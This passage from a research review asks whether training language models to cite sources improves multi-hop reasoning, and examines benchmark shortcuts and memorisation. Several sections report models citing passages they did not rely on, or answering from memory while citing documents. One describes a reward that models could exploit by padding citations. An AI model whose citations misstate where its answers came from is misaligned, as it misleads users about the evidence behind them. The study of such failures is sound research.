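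Training with FineRef improved the citations in the model's first drafts but not the answers. The drafts had a citation F1 of 77.4, compared with 55.6 for the untrained model, but their answer score was 38.6%, slightly below the untrained model's 40.2%. The gain in answers came entirely from the correction step, which raised the score to 43.1%, so if citing helps here, it helps as a way to check a finished draft. Labelling each citation error may have helped the model revise its answer. When Peng and colleagues trained a version without that step, its answer score was only 38.2%, although its citation F1 was still 79.4.

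### When citations make answers worse

Yu and colleagues, who developed C2-Cite, report that better citations do not always come with better answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on three versions of a synthetic dataset, of increasing quality. With plain SFT, moving from the worst version to the best raised citation F1 on ASQA from 34.0 to 47.1, but correctness only from 39.9% to 41.2%.

Yu and colleagues also trained a model on the best version with its citations removed, which provides a matched control. This model gave more correct answers than the one trained with citations. They suggest that citation markers disrupt the patterns a model learned in pre-training by drawing its attention to symbols and away from the content. If writing citations helped a model think, the model trained with them should have done better, although none of the test questions was designed to need several hops.

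The results for C2-Cite give some support to the view that better citations come with better answers. C2-Cite replaces the embedding of a citation marker such as "[3]", the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, with the average embedding of the words in passage 3. Its training loss also includes a term that increases attention from later words to earlier markers, so a marker can carry some of the passage's content into the next sentence. On ASQA, this method raised correctness to 48.8%. Removing the special embeddings lowered correctness to 40.9% and citation F1 from 75.3 to 48.8.

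An ordinary citation gives the model only a number to work from, so C2-Cite's gain is weak evidence about ordinary citation fine-tuning. It does suggest that a citation containing some of the evidence can help the model with the text that follows. But on QAMPARI, the method doubled citation F1 while leaving correctness almost 5 points below the untrained model's.

### The multi-hop results

*LongCite* has the most useful control among the multi-hop results. An existing model, GLM-4, wrote each training answer and then added citations without changing the wording, so deleting the citations restores the original answer. The researchers trained a second copy of each base model on these uncited versions. GPT-4o then rated all the models' answers with any citations removed.

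On HotpotQA, the models trained with citations did better by 1.8 and 4.3 points. There were only 200 questions, so these gains amount to about four and nine correct answers. They are consistent with the view that citing improves reasoning, but they could easily be due to chance. The control may also differ in more than its lack of citations, because the citation-trained models also trained on 76,000 general chat examples, and the description of the control mentions only the question-and-answer pairs.

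The paper's text reports correctness gains of 16% and 28%, but those figures match only the results for summarising government reports. Averaged over all the test sets, the relative gains were 7% and 9%, and on HotpotQA they were 3% and 6%. The researchers compared answers by hand and concluded that citation numbers help a model keep track of which parts of a document it has covered, so that it does not rely too heavily on the beginning. That would explain why summaries improved most. Keeping track in this way would help much less with a question like the one about the Crush Tour, which depends on three particular passages rather than the whole text.

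The improvement in citing was much larger than these gains. On LongBench-Chat, a set of 50 real user queries, the 9-billion-parameter control had a citation F1 of 6.3 when prompted to cite, and the model trained with citations had 63.6. When the control didn't have to cite, its correctness score was 64.6, 3 points below the 67.6 of the model trained with citations.

RAG-RL's answer and citation scores on MuSiQue both rose by much more, but most of the gain in answers came from its format reward. The other rewards then improved citations far more than answers. In ARENA's run without a bonus, answers improved slightly while the passage lists got much worse.

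### Changing the citations without training the model

Citation scores can also change a great deal without any change to the model. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided each source document into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and prompted four models to cite those chunks in their answers. The researchers did not train the models, which received the same text at every chunk size.

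The table compares single-sentence chunks with whichever chunk size gave each model its best citation F1. The changes are relative, so a rise from 50 to 60 would be 20%.

| Model size (parameters) | Best chunk size (sentences) | Change in citation F1 | Change in correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8 | +27.8% | −2.3% |
| 20 billion | 32 | +58.8% | +0.3% |
| 70 billion | 32 | +25.5% | +0.8% |
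| 120 billion | 16 | +18.2% | +4.4% |

In one of their examples, a model correctly answers a question about Alberic III and cites the sentence that names him, but the relationship needed for the answer appears in the sentences that follow. The citation doesn't support the answer when each chunk is a single sentence, but a citation to the same place does when each chunk contains three.

Part of the gain comes from the scoring. A chunk counts towards precision if anything in it is relevant. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this favours large chunks, but argue that the preference for them still reflects a real difficulty in picking out single sentences. Either way, a citation score can rise by a quarter or more while the model answers about as well as before, so a similar rise after fine-tuning does not by itself show better reasoning. But this experiment involved no training, so it cannot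 rule out that learning to cite also improves answers.

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, also worked without training. Their system replaces each quotation a model writes with the closest matching text in the source. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ASQA, this raised the F1 score for finding the right evidence from 12.8 to 61.9. A score for the answers' overlap with the reference fell from 26.7 to 15.3, but that fall is hard to interpret because the system declined to answer after three failed attempts at a valid citation, which happened about 40% of the time on ASQA.

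### What a correlation can and cannot show

Another approach is to check whether the models or answers with the best citations are also the most accurate. Li and colleagues plot their fine-tuned Vicuna's multi-hop scores against its citation precision and recall. Its precision was high but its recall was only moderate, and they suggest the moderate recall may come from missing steps in its training chains. Precision might well track exact match more closely than recall does, because a model that cites the wrong passage has often followed the wrong person or place, while one that omits a citation may still have used the passage.

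Even a very strong correlation would not show that citing well causes better answers if it came from pooling stronger and weaker runs. Suppose that each run $r$ has an overall strength $s_r$, and that its citation precision $P_r$ and exact match $E_r$ both depend on that strength:

$$P_r = a s_r + u_r, \qquad E_r = b s_r + v_r.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are positive constants, and $u_r$ and $v_r$ are random errors unrelated to the strength or to each other. The covariance of the two scores is then

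$$\operatorname{Cov}(P, E) = ab \operatorname{Var}(s),$$

which is positive even though neither score affects the other. The more the runs differ in strength, the closer the correlation gets to 1. Pooling an untrained model that fails on long prompts with a fine-tuned one that copes with them would have this effect.

In the HotpotQA results in *LongCite*, the correlation between citation F1 and correctness is 0.79 across the seven models that the researchers prompted to cite without further training. It falls to 0.43 when the two models fine-tuned to cite are included, because they have the highest citation scores but only middling answers. Among the prompted models, citation quality was partly a sign of general ability. Fine-tuning raised citation quality directly, which made it a poorer guide to whether the answers were correct.

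Comparing a single model's answers avoids this problem, but questions differ in difficulty, which can affect both correctness and citation quality. *LongCite* grouped its 9-billion-parameter model's responses by correctness and found better citations in the more correct groups, which it describes as a "mutually promoting relationship". But if a passage states the answer in one plain sentence, answering the question and citing the source are both easier, so both scores will rise without either helping the other.

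### Room for answers to improve

Flat answer scores are weak evidence against citation training if the answers had little room to improve. Aly and colleagues roughly estimate that room on ASQA. To check their measures, they submitted the retrieved passages themselves as the answer, and these contained only 50.6% of the reference short answers. A model could do little better than that using the passages alone, however well it reasoned, although it might add some answers from memory.

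MistralOrca started at 40.2%, and better use of its sources could have raised that to only about 50%. CaLF raised it by 1.5 points and FineRef by 2.9. That limit does not explain why answers barely improved while citation F1 rose by almost 30 points.

Some of those ten points may not reflect better reasoning, because longer answers tend to score higher on exact-match recall. When Aly and colleagues trained a version of their model without the token that marks the end of an answer, its average answer grew from 71 words to 256, and its score rose from 39.9% to 46.9%. Training could therefore hide a real improvement in reasoning by shortening answers, or create an apparent one by lengthening them.

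Multi-hop tests have a different form of the same problem. If a model already answers most questions correctly, or finds the answers by shortcuts, citing better can correct few mistakes. Answer scores can be evidence against citation training only on questions that the model gets wrong even though the passages contain what it needs. None of the ALCE results isolates such questions. Among the multi-hop results, only *LongCite* has a control without citations, on 200 questions from a dataset with known shortcuts. Citation and answer scores move separately, which is enough to reject citation quality as a measure of reasoning but doesn't show whether learning to cite helps on harder chains.

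## Whether citations cover every step the answer depends on

An overall citation score does not show which step of a chain lacks a source. If an answer to the Crush Tour question cites only passage 19, the reader can check the genre but not how the model got from the tour to the record label. A model that reasons through a chain and reports its reasoning should cite the early passages as reliably as the one containing the answer. Models often cite the last passage and omit earlier ones, although this does not always mean that they skipped the earlier steps.

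### Right answers with incomplete citations

Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, used a benchmark called CiteControl to measure whether citations cover every step an answer depends on. Their example is a question about when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Document 2 states that Kinshasa is the capital, and document 4 reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. They call the answer "1960" a response failure, because no document supports it and so no citation could be right. They call it a citation failure if the model answers "28 March 2004" but cites document 3 instead of document 2, because the answer is right but the evidence is incomplete.

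A citation score averaged over all answers mixes these two faults. CiteControl separates them by measuring evidence recall only on the questions a model answered correctly. It counts the model's citations in order, up to one more than the number needed, so a model gains little by citing everything.

Each question comes with about 20 documents. SQuAD and BoolQ questions need only one passage. SQuAD answers appear in it word for word, but BoolQ answers are "yes" or "no" and so do not. MuSiQue questions need two to four passages. NeoQA uses invented news articles, and its questions are either two-hop or about how much time passed between two events.

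The table gives evidence recall on correctly answered questions, in per cent. The last column is the share of MuSiQue questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | SQuAD | BoolQ | MuSiQue | NeoQA | MuSiQue answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.4 | 41.1 | 14.1 | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.7 | 98.0 | 46.0 | 50.3 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1 | 99.5 | 54.3 | 63.7 | 36.4 |
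| Ministral-8B | 96.7 | 99.3 | 44.0 | 53.2 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.7 | 86.4 | 39.4 | 23.4 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.0 | 95.6 | 45.0 | 38.4 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.8 | 99.5 | 59.1 | 76.3 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 99.7 | 68.8 | 72.0 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.3 | 99.8 | 75.6 | 70.5 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 99.7 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 33.5 |

Every model with at least 3 billion parameters cited almost perfectly when one passage was enough, but all the models did much worse when the answer needed several. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 99.8% on SQuAD to 73.8% on MuSiQue, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 97.1% to 54.3%. These scores cover only the questions each model answered correctly. Over all MuSiQue questions, Qwen3-8B recalled 55.4% of the evidence, 13 points less than on the ones it got right. Comparisons between models are rougher because each model answered a different set of questions correctly.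 For Qwen3-0.6B, that set has only about 120 MuSiQue questions.

Buchmann and Gurevych prompted these models with three examples and did not fine-tune them to cite, so their results show where citing is hard but not whether training helps. The prompt also asked for a short answer without explanation, followed by the citations, as in "1960 [5] [9]". A chain-of-citation might do better because it gives each early passage its own step to support.

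### Why the early passages go missing

Recall was highest for the passage that contained the answer and dropped sharply for earlier hops. In the Kinshasa example, the words "28 March 2004" appear in document 4, so a model can find that citation by matching text. Nothing in the date points to document 2, so to cite it, the model has to retrace why a coup in Kinshasa answers a question about the Congo. Across MuSiQue, the final passage contains on average 97% of the words in the answer, while the earlier passages contain 7% to 12%, about the same as the distractors.

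The lack of matching words cannot be the whole explanation, because the models cited well on BoolQ, where the passage does not contain the answer either. Most models also cited better on NeoQA's time-span questions, where neither article contains the answer, than on its two-hop questions, where one article does. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that an obvious match biases models towards one document at the expense of the others.

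A revised version of the paper reports tests of 18 models and examines their errors. On MuSiQue, the models cited too few passages, but most of those they cited were correct. Llama-3.1-8B answered 734 questions correctly but with incomplete citations. Those answers had 1.3 too few citations on average, and about 87% of the citations they included were correct. GPT-5.2, a much stronger commercial model, still gave 504 such answers, which were one citation short on average.

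Some of these omissions could be accurate. A model that already knows Kinshasa is the capital may not have needed document 2, so leaving it out would correctly reflect where the answer came from. The revised paper has some evidence that this isn't the main cause. If models were using memory in place of the early passages, citation recall should be lower on MuSiQue questions that a model can answer without any documents, but it was higher. However, a model can know one hop without knowing the whole answer, and questions about familiar subjects may be easier to cite.

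Better coverage does not require better reasoning either. The same researchers combined each model's citations with its attention to each document and the rankings from two search algorithms. On MuSiQue, this raised recall from 54.3% to 80.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 14.1% to 76.8% for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, without changing the answers. The combined method had an advantage because it always returned one passage more than the question needed, whereas a model could stop citing early.

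### Models trained to cite

Nobody seems to have repeated this hop-by-hop measurement on a model fine-tuned to cite. The closest results come from *SelfCite*, which tested LongCite-8B, a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on LongCite's cited answers. On HotpotQA, LongCite-8B's citation recall was 60.8%, against 20.2% for an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B chat model prompted to cite. Fine-tuning therefore helps a lot, but LongCite-8B's recall on HotpotQA was still lower than its recall on questions about a single document (74.8%) and its precision on HotpotQA (77.9%).

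These figures include wrong answers and do not separate the hops. They are based on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited text supported each statement the model wrote. Recall measured this way can miss omissions that CiteControl counts, because an answer that never mentions the record label is not penalized for failing to cite a source for it.

Imitating incomplete examples may be one cause of the gap in recall, as it may have been for Li and colleagues' Vicuna and for DecompTune before reinforcement learning.

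### Citations in long research reports

Research agents do much longer tasks, searching the web repeatedly and then writing a cited report. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models research questions from a pool of 130 and checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was about the right topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and 81% to 96% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of claims were supported by the cited page.

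When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages, so the citations kept their form even though they supported a smaller share of the claims.

But part of the decline may come from the scoring, which compares a claim with each cited page separately. Suppose a report states that a coup took place in the Congolese capital on 28 March 2004 and cites one page for the capital and another for the coup. Neither page supports the whole claim, so both citations could fail even though the two pages together fully support it. Reports based on more searches probably contain more such claims.

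Some steps also don't need their own citation. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, asked annotators where each statement in 1,200 cited answers came from. The annotators traced 87.0% of the statements to the retrieved passages and 9.3% to earlier statements in the same answer, as when a model draws a conclusion from facts it has just given. A fair test of coverage would require citations for the facts but not for the conclusion.

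### Whether the model used the passage it cites

All these scores measure whether the cited passages support the answer, not whether the model relied on them. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) define a citation as faithful if the passage was in the prompt, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. If a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then finds a passage that agrees, the citation is correct, but the passage had no causal effect on the statement. They call this post-rationalisation.

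This definition suggests two tests. One is to alter the relevant fact in the cited passage, after which the model should change its statement or rely on different evidence. The other is to add irrelevant text; if the answer stays the same, the citation should too.

Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to give answers grounded in documents. They took a few words that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to the end of another document. Then they asked the question again. When the same words reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random document and 57% of the time if it was one the model had considered relevant but had not cited. The 57% is the share of these planted passages that the model cited, although the paper's abstract describes the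 result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. Command R+ also drafts an answer without citations before it writes the cited version, which makes citing after the fact more likely.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control in which they left out the planted words. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode. This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets and for 3% on a set of web texts. When the altered document was one that the model already cited for something else, all of the new answers cited it without the planted words and 79% to 90% cited it with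 them, so the planted words do not explain the high rate.

They then tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers. None was detectably more faithful, and one was 3 points worse on the web texts. The experiment could have detected a change of about 7 points. The agents had to answer from fixed passages instead of searching, so their behaviour in normal use might differ. Still, the results fit the training method, since a reward for correct answers does not encourage a model to cite the passage it used.

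Planting words can move a citation, which shows that surface matching influences the choice of marker. It does not show that the answer came from memory, since the model may well have used the article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan note that the planted passage contains the words, so citing it might count as following instructions.

### Altering the fact in the passage

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) used the other test. The researchers found a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. A model that gives the false value is using the passages, while one that repeats the original is using its memory. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share generally rose with size, from 1.2% at half a billion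 parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. The share also depends on how far the researchers moved the date. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 4.6% with small changes and 16.3% with very large ones, presumably because an implausible date is easier to reject.

The four larger models cited passages for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims they took from the passages. Readers therefore cannot use citations to tell the two apart. An automatic support checker did no better than chance, even though the altered passages contradicted the remembered dates. A better checker might have caught those contradictions. But in ordinary use, where the passage agrees with the model's memory, checking whether it supports the claim could not reveal that the model had not used the passage.

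Even a model that knows the Congolese capital may still have taken it from document 2. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passage in 191 of those. The experiment used prompted models and ASQA questions, which are not multi-hop, so the rate for early hops could be quite different.

A single HotpotQA case in *ProvenAI* (2026) suggests that correct citations may not show which documents affect a model's output. Asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, a model answered correctly and cited both of the right documents. The researchers then removed each of the ten documents in turn. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or the set of citations.

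### Training models to cite what they use

*SelfCite* turns passage removal into a training signal. For a statement $r$, source text $C$ and cited sentences $E$, the reward is

$$R(E) = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to its own statement. The reward is high if the statement stays likely when the model sees only the cited sentences and becomes unlikely when it sees everything else. The researchers sampled up to ten alternative citations for each statement, selected the one with the highest reward, and trained LongCite-8B to prefer it to the original.

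Training on about 2,000 examples raised citation recall on HotpotQA from 60.8% to 69.4% and precision from 77.9% to 82.3%. Answer correctness went from 69.3% to 67.5%, so citing more of the evidence did not improve the answers. To keep the model from exploiting the reward by citing more text, the researchers padded the rejected citations to the length of the preferred ones. Without the padding, average citation length nearly doubled and precision fell to 62.9%.

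A reward of this kind may still fail to encourage citations for the early hops. Suppose a model has not learned the Congolese capital. It gives "28 March 2004" a probability of 0.3 with document 4 alone, 0.8 with documents 2 and 4, and 0.01 without document 4. The reward is $\log(0.3/0.01) \approx 3.4$ for citing document 4 alone and about 4.4 for citing both, so training favours the complete citation. If the model has already learned the capital, the probability with document 4 alone is also 0.8. The reward is then about 4.4 either way, so training does not encourage the model to add document 2.

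Abbas and colleagues found that scores based on removing or isolating passages only weakly indicate whether a claim came from memory. They measured how often each method ranked a claim from memory above one from the passages, where 0.5 is chance. The two scores of this kind that make up SelfCite's reward averaged 0.59 and 0.67. Removing a passage takes away support for the answer but does not force the model to choose between the passage and its memory, as putting a false date in the passage does.

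Training can target faithfulness more directly. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), an untrained model credited a passage for its answer in 98% of cases where the passage had influenced the answer and 65% of cases where it had not. After counterfactual training, which draws on how a model's answers change when its input changes, those figures fell to 86–92% and 21–38%. The test used only multiple-choice questions, but it shows that a model can learn to report more accurately which passages influenced its answers.

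### Good reasoning with bad citations, and the reverse

Omitting a citation is a different fault from citing a source the answer does not use. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) points out that, in legal reasoning, a model can invent a citation while its verdict follows the real authority, or cite a real authority that its verdict does not depend on.

In the Kinshasa question, evidence recall can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. One model identifies the capital, finds the coup there, and answers "28 March 2004", but cites only document 4, so its evidence recall is 50%. Another takes a shortcut, copying the date from document 4 because no other document mentions a coup, without checking where the coup happened. It then adds a citation to document 2, which mentions the Congo's capital, because answers in its training examples usually cite two documents. Its evidence recall is 100%.

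Citation fine-tuning would make both models more likely to cite documents 2 and 4, but CiteControl would record an improvement only for the first model, whose reasoning was already sound. Telling the models apart requires changing the documents and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

Even a citation that passes such a test may not have helped the model reason. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) tested five video models that learned to cite regions of the picture in their reasoning. Blacking out the cited regions made 9.7% of correct answers wrong, compared with 4.5% for random regions of the same size, so the answers did depend on what the models cited. But as the paper notes, a model could rely on the same regions without citing anything, so this result does not show that writing reasoning with citations caused the dependence.

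## What a rise or fall on a multi-hop benchmark shows

Much of the disagreement about citation fine-tuning concerns scores on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Those scores measure multi-step reasoning only on questions that require it, and many don't. A model can also reason well and score badly because it lacks a fact or words its answer differently from the reference.

### Keyword matching in HotpotQA

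Yang and colleagues built HotpotQA from links between Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers read the opening paragraphs of two linked articles and wrote a question that needed both. A typical "bridge" question asks when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, so the reader has to identify Thom Yorke before looking for his date of birth. Other questions compare two things, such as whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country. A search program selected distractor paragraphs that shared words with the question.

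The workers never saw the distractors, so they could not check whether their questions still needed both steps. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) discusses a question that asks what title the IFFHS, a football statistics body, gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. A model is meant to identify the father, Peter, first. But only one passage mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, so a model can match those words and answer "World's Best Goalkeeper" without knowing who the father is. Jiang and Bansal found this kind of shortcut in 26 of 50 bridge questions. Yang and colleagues had judged 92% of their development questions to be multi-hop. The two findings are compatible because a question can need two facts in principle and still have a shortcut in its particular set of passages.

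Jiang and Bansal then blocked the shortcut. They copied the passage containing the answer, changed the names and the answer, and added the copy to the prompt, so someone else was also "World's Best Defender". The original answer stayed correct, but the keywords now matched two candidates. They tested two reading models, one of which worked through the question in two stages, and trained each with and without the extra task of marking the sentences that support the answer. The table gives exact match in per cent.

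| Model | Trained to mark evidence | Ordinary passages | Misleading passages added | Misleading passages in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage | No | 42.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| One-stage | Yes | 43.1 | 34.0 | 44.7 |
| Two-stage | No | 47.7 | 34.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-stage | Yes | 46.4 | 32.3 | 46.9 |

Training models to mark evidence, which is similar to citing, changed scores on the ordinary HotpotQA test by only about a point in either direction. On a test with misleading passages, it raised the one-stage model's score by 7 points and lowered the two-stage model's by 2. When the training data also had misleading passages, it raised both models' scores by 6 to 7 points. These were small networks that selected text rather than writing it, so the results may not apply to language models. But they show that learning to identify evidence can improve how a model reads while barely changing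 its ordinary HotpotQA score, so a flat score is weak evidence against citation training.

### Templates in 2WikiMultiHopQA

Ho and colleagues used 28 logical rules to generate some of their template questions. Wikidata lists Nancy Hanks Lincoln as Abraham Lincoln's mother and James Hanks as her father, so a rule produces a question asking who Lincoln's maternal grandfather was. They kept such a question only if the first article named the linking person, such as Lincoln's mother, but not the answer.

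This check separates the facts, but a model can still pick out the answer by its type or position. A single-hop model averaged 86.7% F1 on the full 2Wiki set in cross-validation. Ho and colleagues put the questions it solved into the training data and drew the test questions from the rest, which made the test harder. But about 92% of the training questions (154,878 of 167,454) had been solved by a single-hop model, so fine-tuning on them gives a model a lot of practice with questions where a shortcut works. Large gains like those *CRAFT* reports on 2Wiki after training on its questions are therefore weaker evidence of better reasoning than equal gains on MuSiQue.

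### Disconnected reasoning

To measure how much a given model uses shortcuts, rather than only show that they exist, *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) defines disconnected reasoning as reaching the answer without using one supporting fact to select or interpret another. Its example question asks which country became independent at the start of the Cold War. A model that picks the only passage about a country gaining independence will answer "India" correctly without checking when the Cold War began.

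For a question with two supporting passages, the test works like this:

1. Remove the first supporting passage and record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Restore that passage, remove the second one, and record the answer and confidence again.
3. Keep whichever answer had the higher confidence.

If that answer is right, the model reached it without seeing both facts together. XLNet, a strong language model at the time, had an answer F1 of 71.9% on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points of that depended on having both facts. A much simpler earlier network had about as many points that depended on both facts, so most of XLNet's apparent improvement over it came from disconnected reasoning.

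Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the test penalises a model for using facts it has already learned. If a model has learned that Peter Schmeichel is Kasper's father, it can reason through both hops without the passage about Kasper, but the test will still count its answer as disconnected. Current language models have learned far more facts than XLNet had, so the test would overstate their use of shortcuts.

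### MuSiQue's filters

Trivedi and colleagues designed MuSiQue the following year so that models would not benefit from disconnected reasoning. A model that gets each hop right 90% of the time completes at most 73% of three-hop chains. If it could answer the last hop without the first two 80% of the time, it would score higher by skipping them.

Trivedi and colleagues therefore tested each link between single-hop questions before joining them. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" leads to Sam Nujoma, and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" leads to Hifikepunye Pohamba. Before combining such a pair, they hid Nujoma's name in the second question and gave it to a trained model along with the supporting passage and nine distractors. If the model could still find the answer, they normally discarded the pair. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed this test. The distractors in the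 finished dataset are passages that support other questions, so they are hard to distinguish from the relevant ones by style or subject. The team also made sure that no training question shared a single-hop question, answer or supporting passage with a test question.

They then trained deliberately restricted models on 20,000 questions from each dataset. The table gives answer F1 in per cent. The last row is for a model trained and tested with the supporting passages split up, as in the test for disconnected reasoning.

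| What the model could use | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and one passage | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| The passages but not the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| The question but no passages | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Never all the supporting passages at once | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

On 2Wiki, a model that never saw the question got half the available F1. Its F1 for identifying the supporting passages was even higher, at 92.0%, compared with 67.6% on HotpotQA and zero on MuSiQue. The supporting passages in 2Wiki presumably stand out because they refer to one another and the distractors don't. A model fine-tuned on 2Wiki could therefore learn to cite nearly all the right passages without reading the question, so high recall of supporting passages there is weak evidence of reasoning.

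MuSiQue isn't free of shortcuts either, since a model could reach an F1 of 32% from one passage. Scores split by number of hops give another clue to whether a model is taking shortcuts, because a model that works through every hop should do worse on longer chains, while one that skips to the last hop should not. Trivedi and colleagues' best step-by-step model scored 57.9%, 47.9% and 28.1% on questions with two, three and four hops, while a model that answered in one go stayed around 42% at all three lengths.

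Li and colleagues report the same breakdown for their prompted and fine-tuned models. ChatGPT scored 37.0% at every length when it cited its steps. The fine-tuned Vicuna scored 42.7%, 35.7% and 29.7% on two-, three- and four-hop questions when it cited its steps, and 35.7%, 27.1% and 34.8% when it gave only the answer. The steady decline with citations could mean that the model was working through the chain, or that its training examples were mostly two-hop. Vicuna's scores declined in much the same way when it wrote out the chain without citations (41.6%, 35.5% and 31.9%), so the citations were probably not the cause. There were only about 90 four-hop questions, so the four-hop scores are uncertain by around five points.

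### Do current models still use shortcuts?

The restricted models above learned their shortcuts from thousands of training questions. A model that has only been prompted has had less opportunity to learn them, but fine-tuning on these datasets provides that opportunity. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) reports that the older adversarial passages no longer adequately test large language models. Every model in the study, including GPT-4, struggled with its replacement passages, which contain a complete but wrong chain of reasoning, so such passages can still mislead a model that no longer relies on simple keyword matching.

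A newer worry is that models have memorised the answers. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on the benchmark questions with no passages. GPT-4o's exact match was 41% on HotpotQA, 35% on 2Wiki and 27% on MuSiQue. Qwen2.5-7B, the model used in several of the reinforcement learning experiments, scored 26%, 24% and 9%. Fang and colleagues interpret such scores as evidence that the benchmarks leaked into training data. But a model can know who directed a film without having seen the question, and it can guess correctly on yes-or-no questions and choices between two names. The restricted model reached an F1 of 27% on 2Wiki with no passages, presumably mostly by guessing, so Qwen's 24% there is weak evidence of memorisation.

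Fang and colleagues also reworded the questions to contradict the originals but left the passages unchanged. On HotpotQA, the models still gave the original answer 13% to 40% of the time. Memorisation would explain this, but so would keyword matching, because the altered question still shares most of its words with the same passage.

Rewording 2Wiki questions without changing their meaning lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 83% to 50%, which looks like reliance on familiar wording, but raised the score of Microsoft's Phi-4 from 63% to 80%. Some of the rewording probably made questions clearer or changed the form of answer they seemed to require.

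Finally, they rewrote the evidence to contradict the models' existing knowledge, for example by changing "Dubai" to "Mars", and most scores fell. HotpotQA scores fell less when the replacement facts were random, so part of the drop came from how strongly the new text conflicted with that knowledge. A model may disregard an absurd claim even if it has not memorised the test.

Benchmark designers have started to remove guessable questions in advance. *RECON* (2026), a test of compositional reasoning over long case files, gave its initial 1,604 questions to three models without the files. It discarded any question that at least two models answered correctly. The final evaluation set has 1,414 questions.

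### When the facts are missing

A model's score can fall, or fail to rise, because the model lacks the facts a question requires. Gu and colleagues asked models each hop of their closed-book, four-hop questions separately, then grouped the full questions by how many hops a model got wrong. When a model got all four hops right, telling it to think step by step raised its accuracy on the full question by an average of 21.9 points. When it got three wrong, the same instruction lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Better reasoning would therefore barely change scores on questions where the model lacks most of the facts. This is one reason to give less weight to the flat closed-book results of Chen and colleagues' contract-trained models on HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

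With live retrieval, the model searches for passages while it answers, and a failed early search can make every later one fail. Mo and colleagues measured this in a system in which GPT-4.1-mini breaks a MuSiQue question into smaller questions and retrieves three passages for each. According to their language-model judge, the passages retrieved so far contained the needed fact at 68.5% of first hops, 43.7% of second hops, 30.7% of third hops and 18.5% of fourth hops. Even a model that reasoned perfectly from its passages would fail most long chains, and it could not cite the missing evidence.

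Mo and colleagues divide the hops into three groups. In 30.7% of hops, the system had not retrieved the reference passage. In 27.3%, it had retrieved the passage, but the judge could not find the fact there. In the remaining 42.0%, it had retrieved the passage and the judge found the fact in it. The second group includes hops where the dataset is at fault. For example, the reference passage for the Crush Tour question describes a jazz album instead of the genre of a record label.

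But the even split between the first two groups is misleading. When Mo and colleagues counted a passage as retrieved only if the search at that hop had found it, 598 hops, about 9%, had the passage without the fact. Under the looser count, roughly 1,160 more hops had their passage, and nearly all of them lacked the fact. Those passages may have arrived only during a later search, after the point the judge was assessing, which would explain the missing facts. On the stricter count, about four fifths of the missing facts were missing because the search had not found the passage. The share of hops with a passage but no fact also stayed near 9% at every depth, so the steep decline from first to fourth hop comes from retrieval alone.

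The system answered 51.9% of the questions correctly, although the second fact was available for only 43.7% of them. Unless the judge missed the fact in some cases, some of the correct answers must have come from memory, shortcuts or passages found later. Scores with live retrieval can therefore understate a model's reasoning on some questions and overstate it on others.

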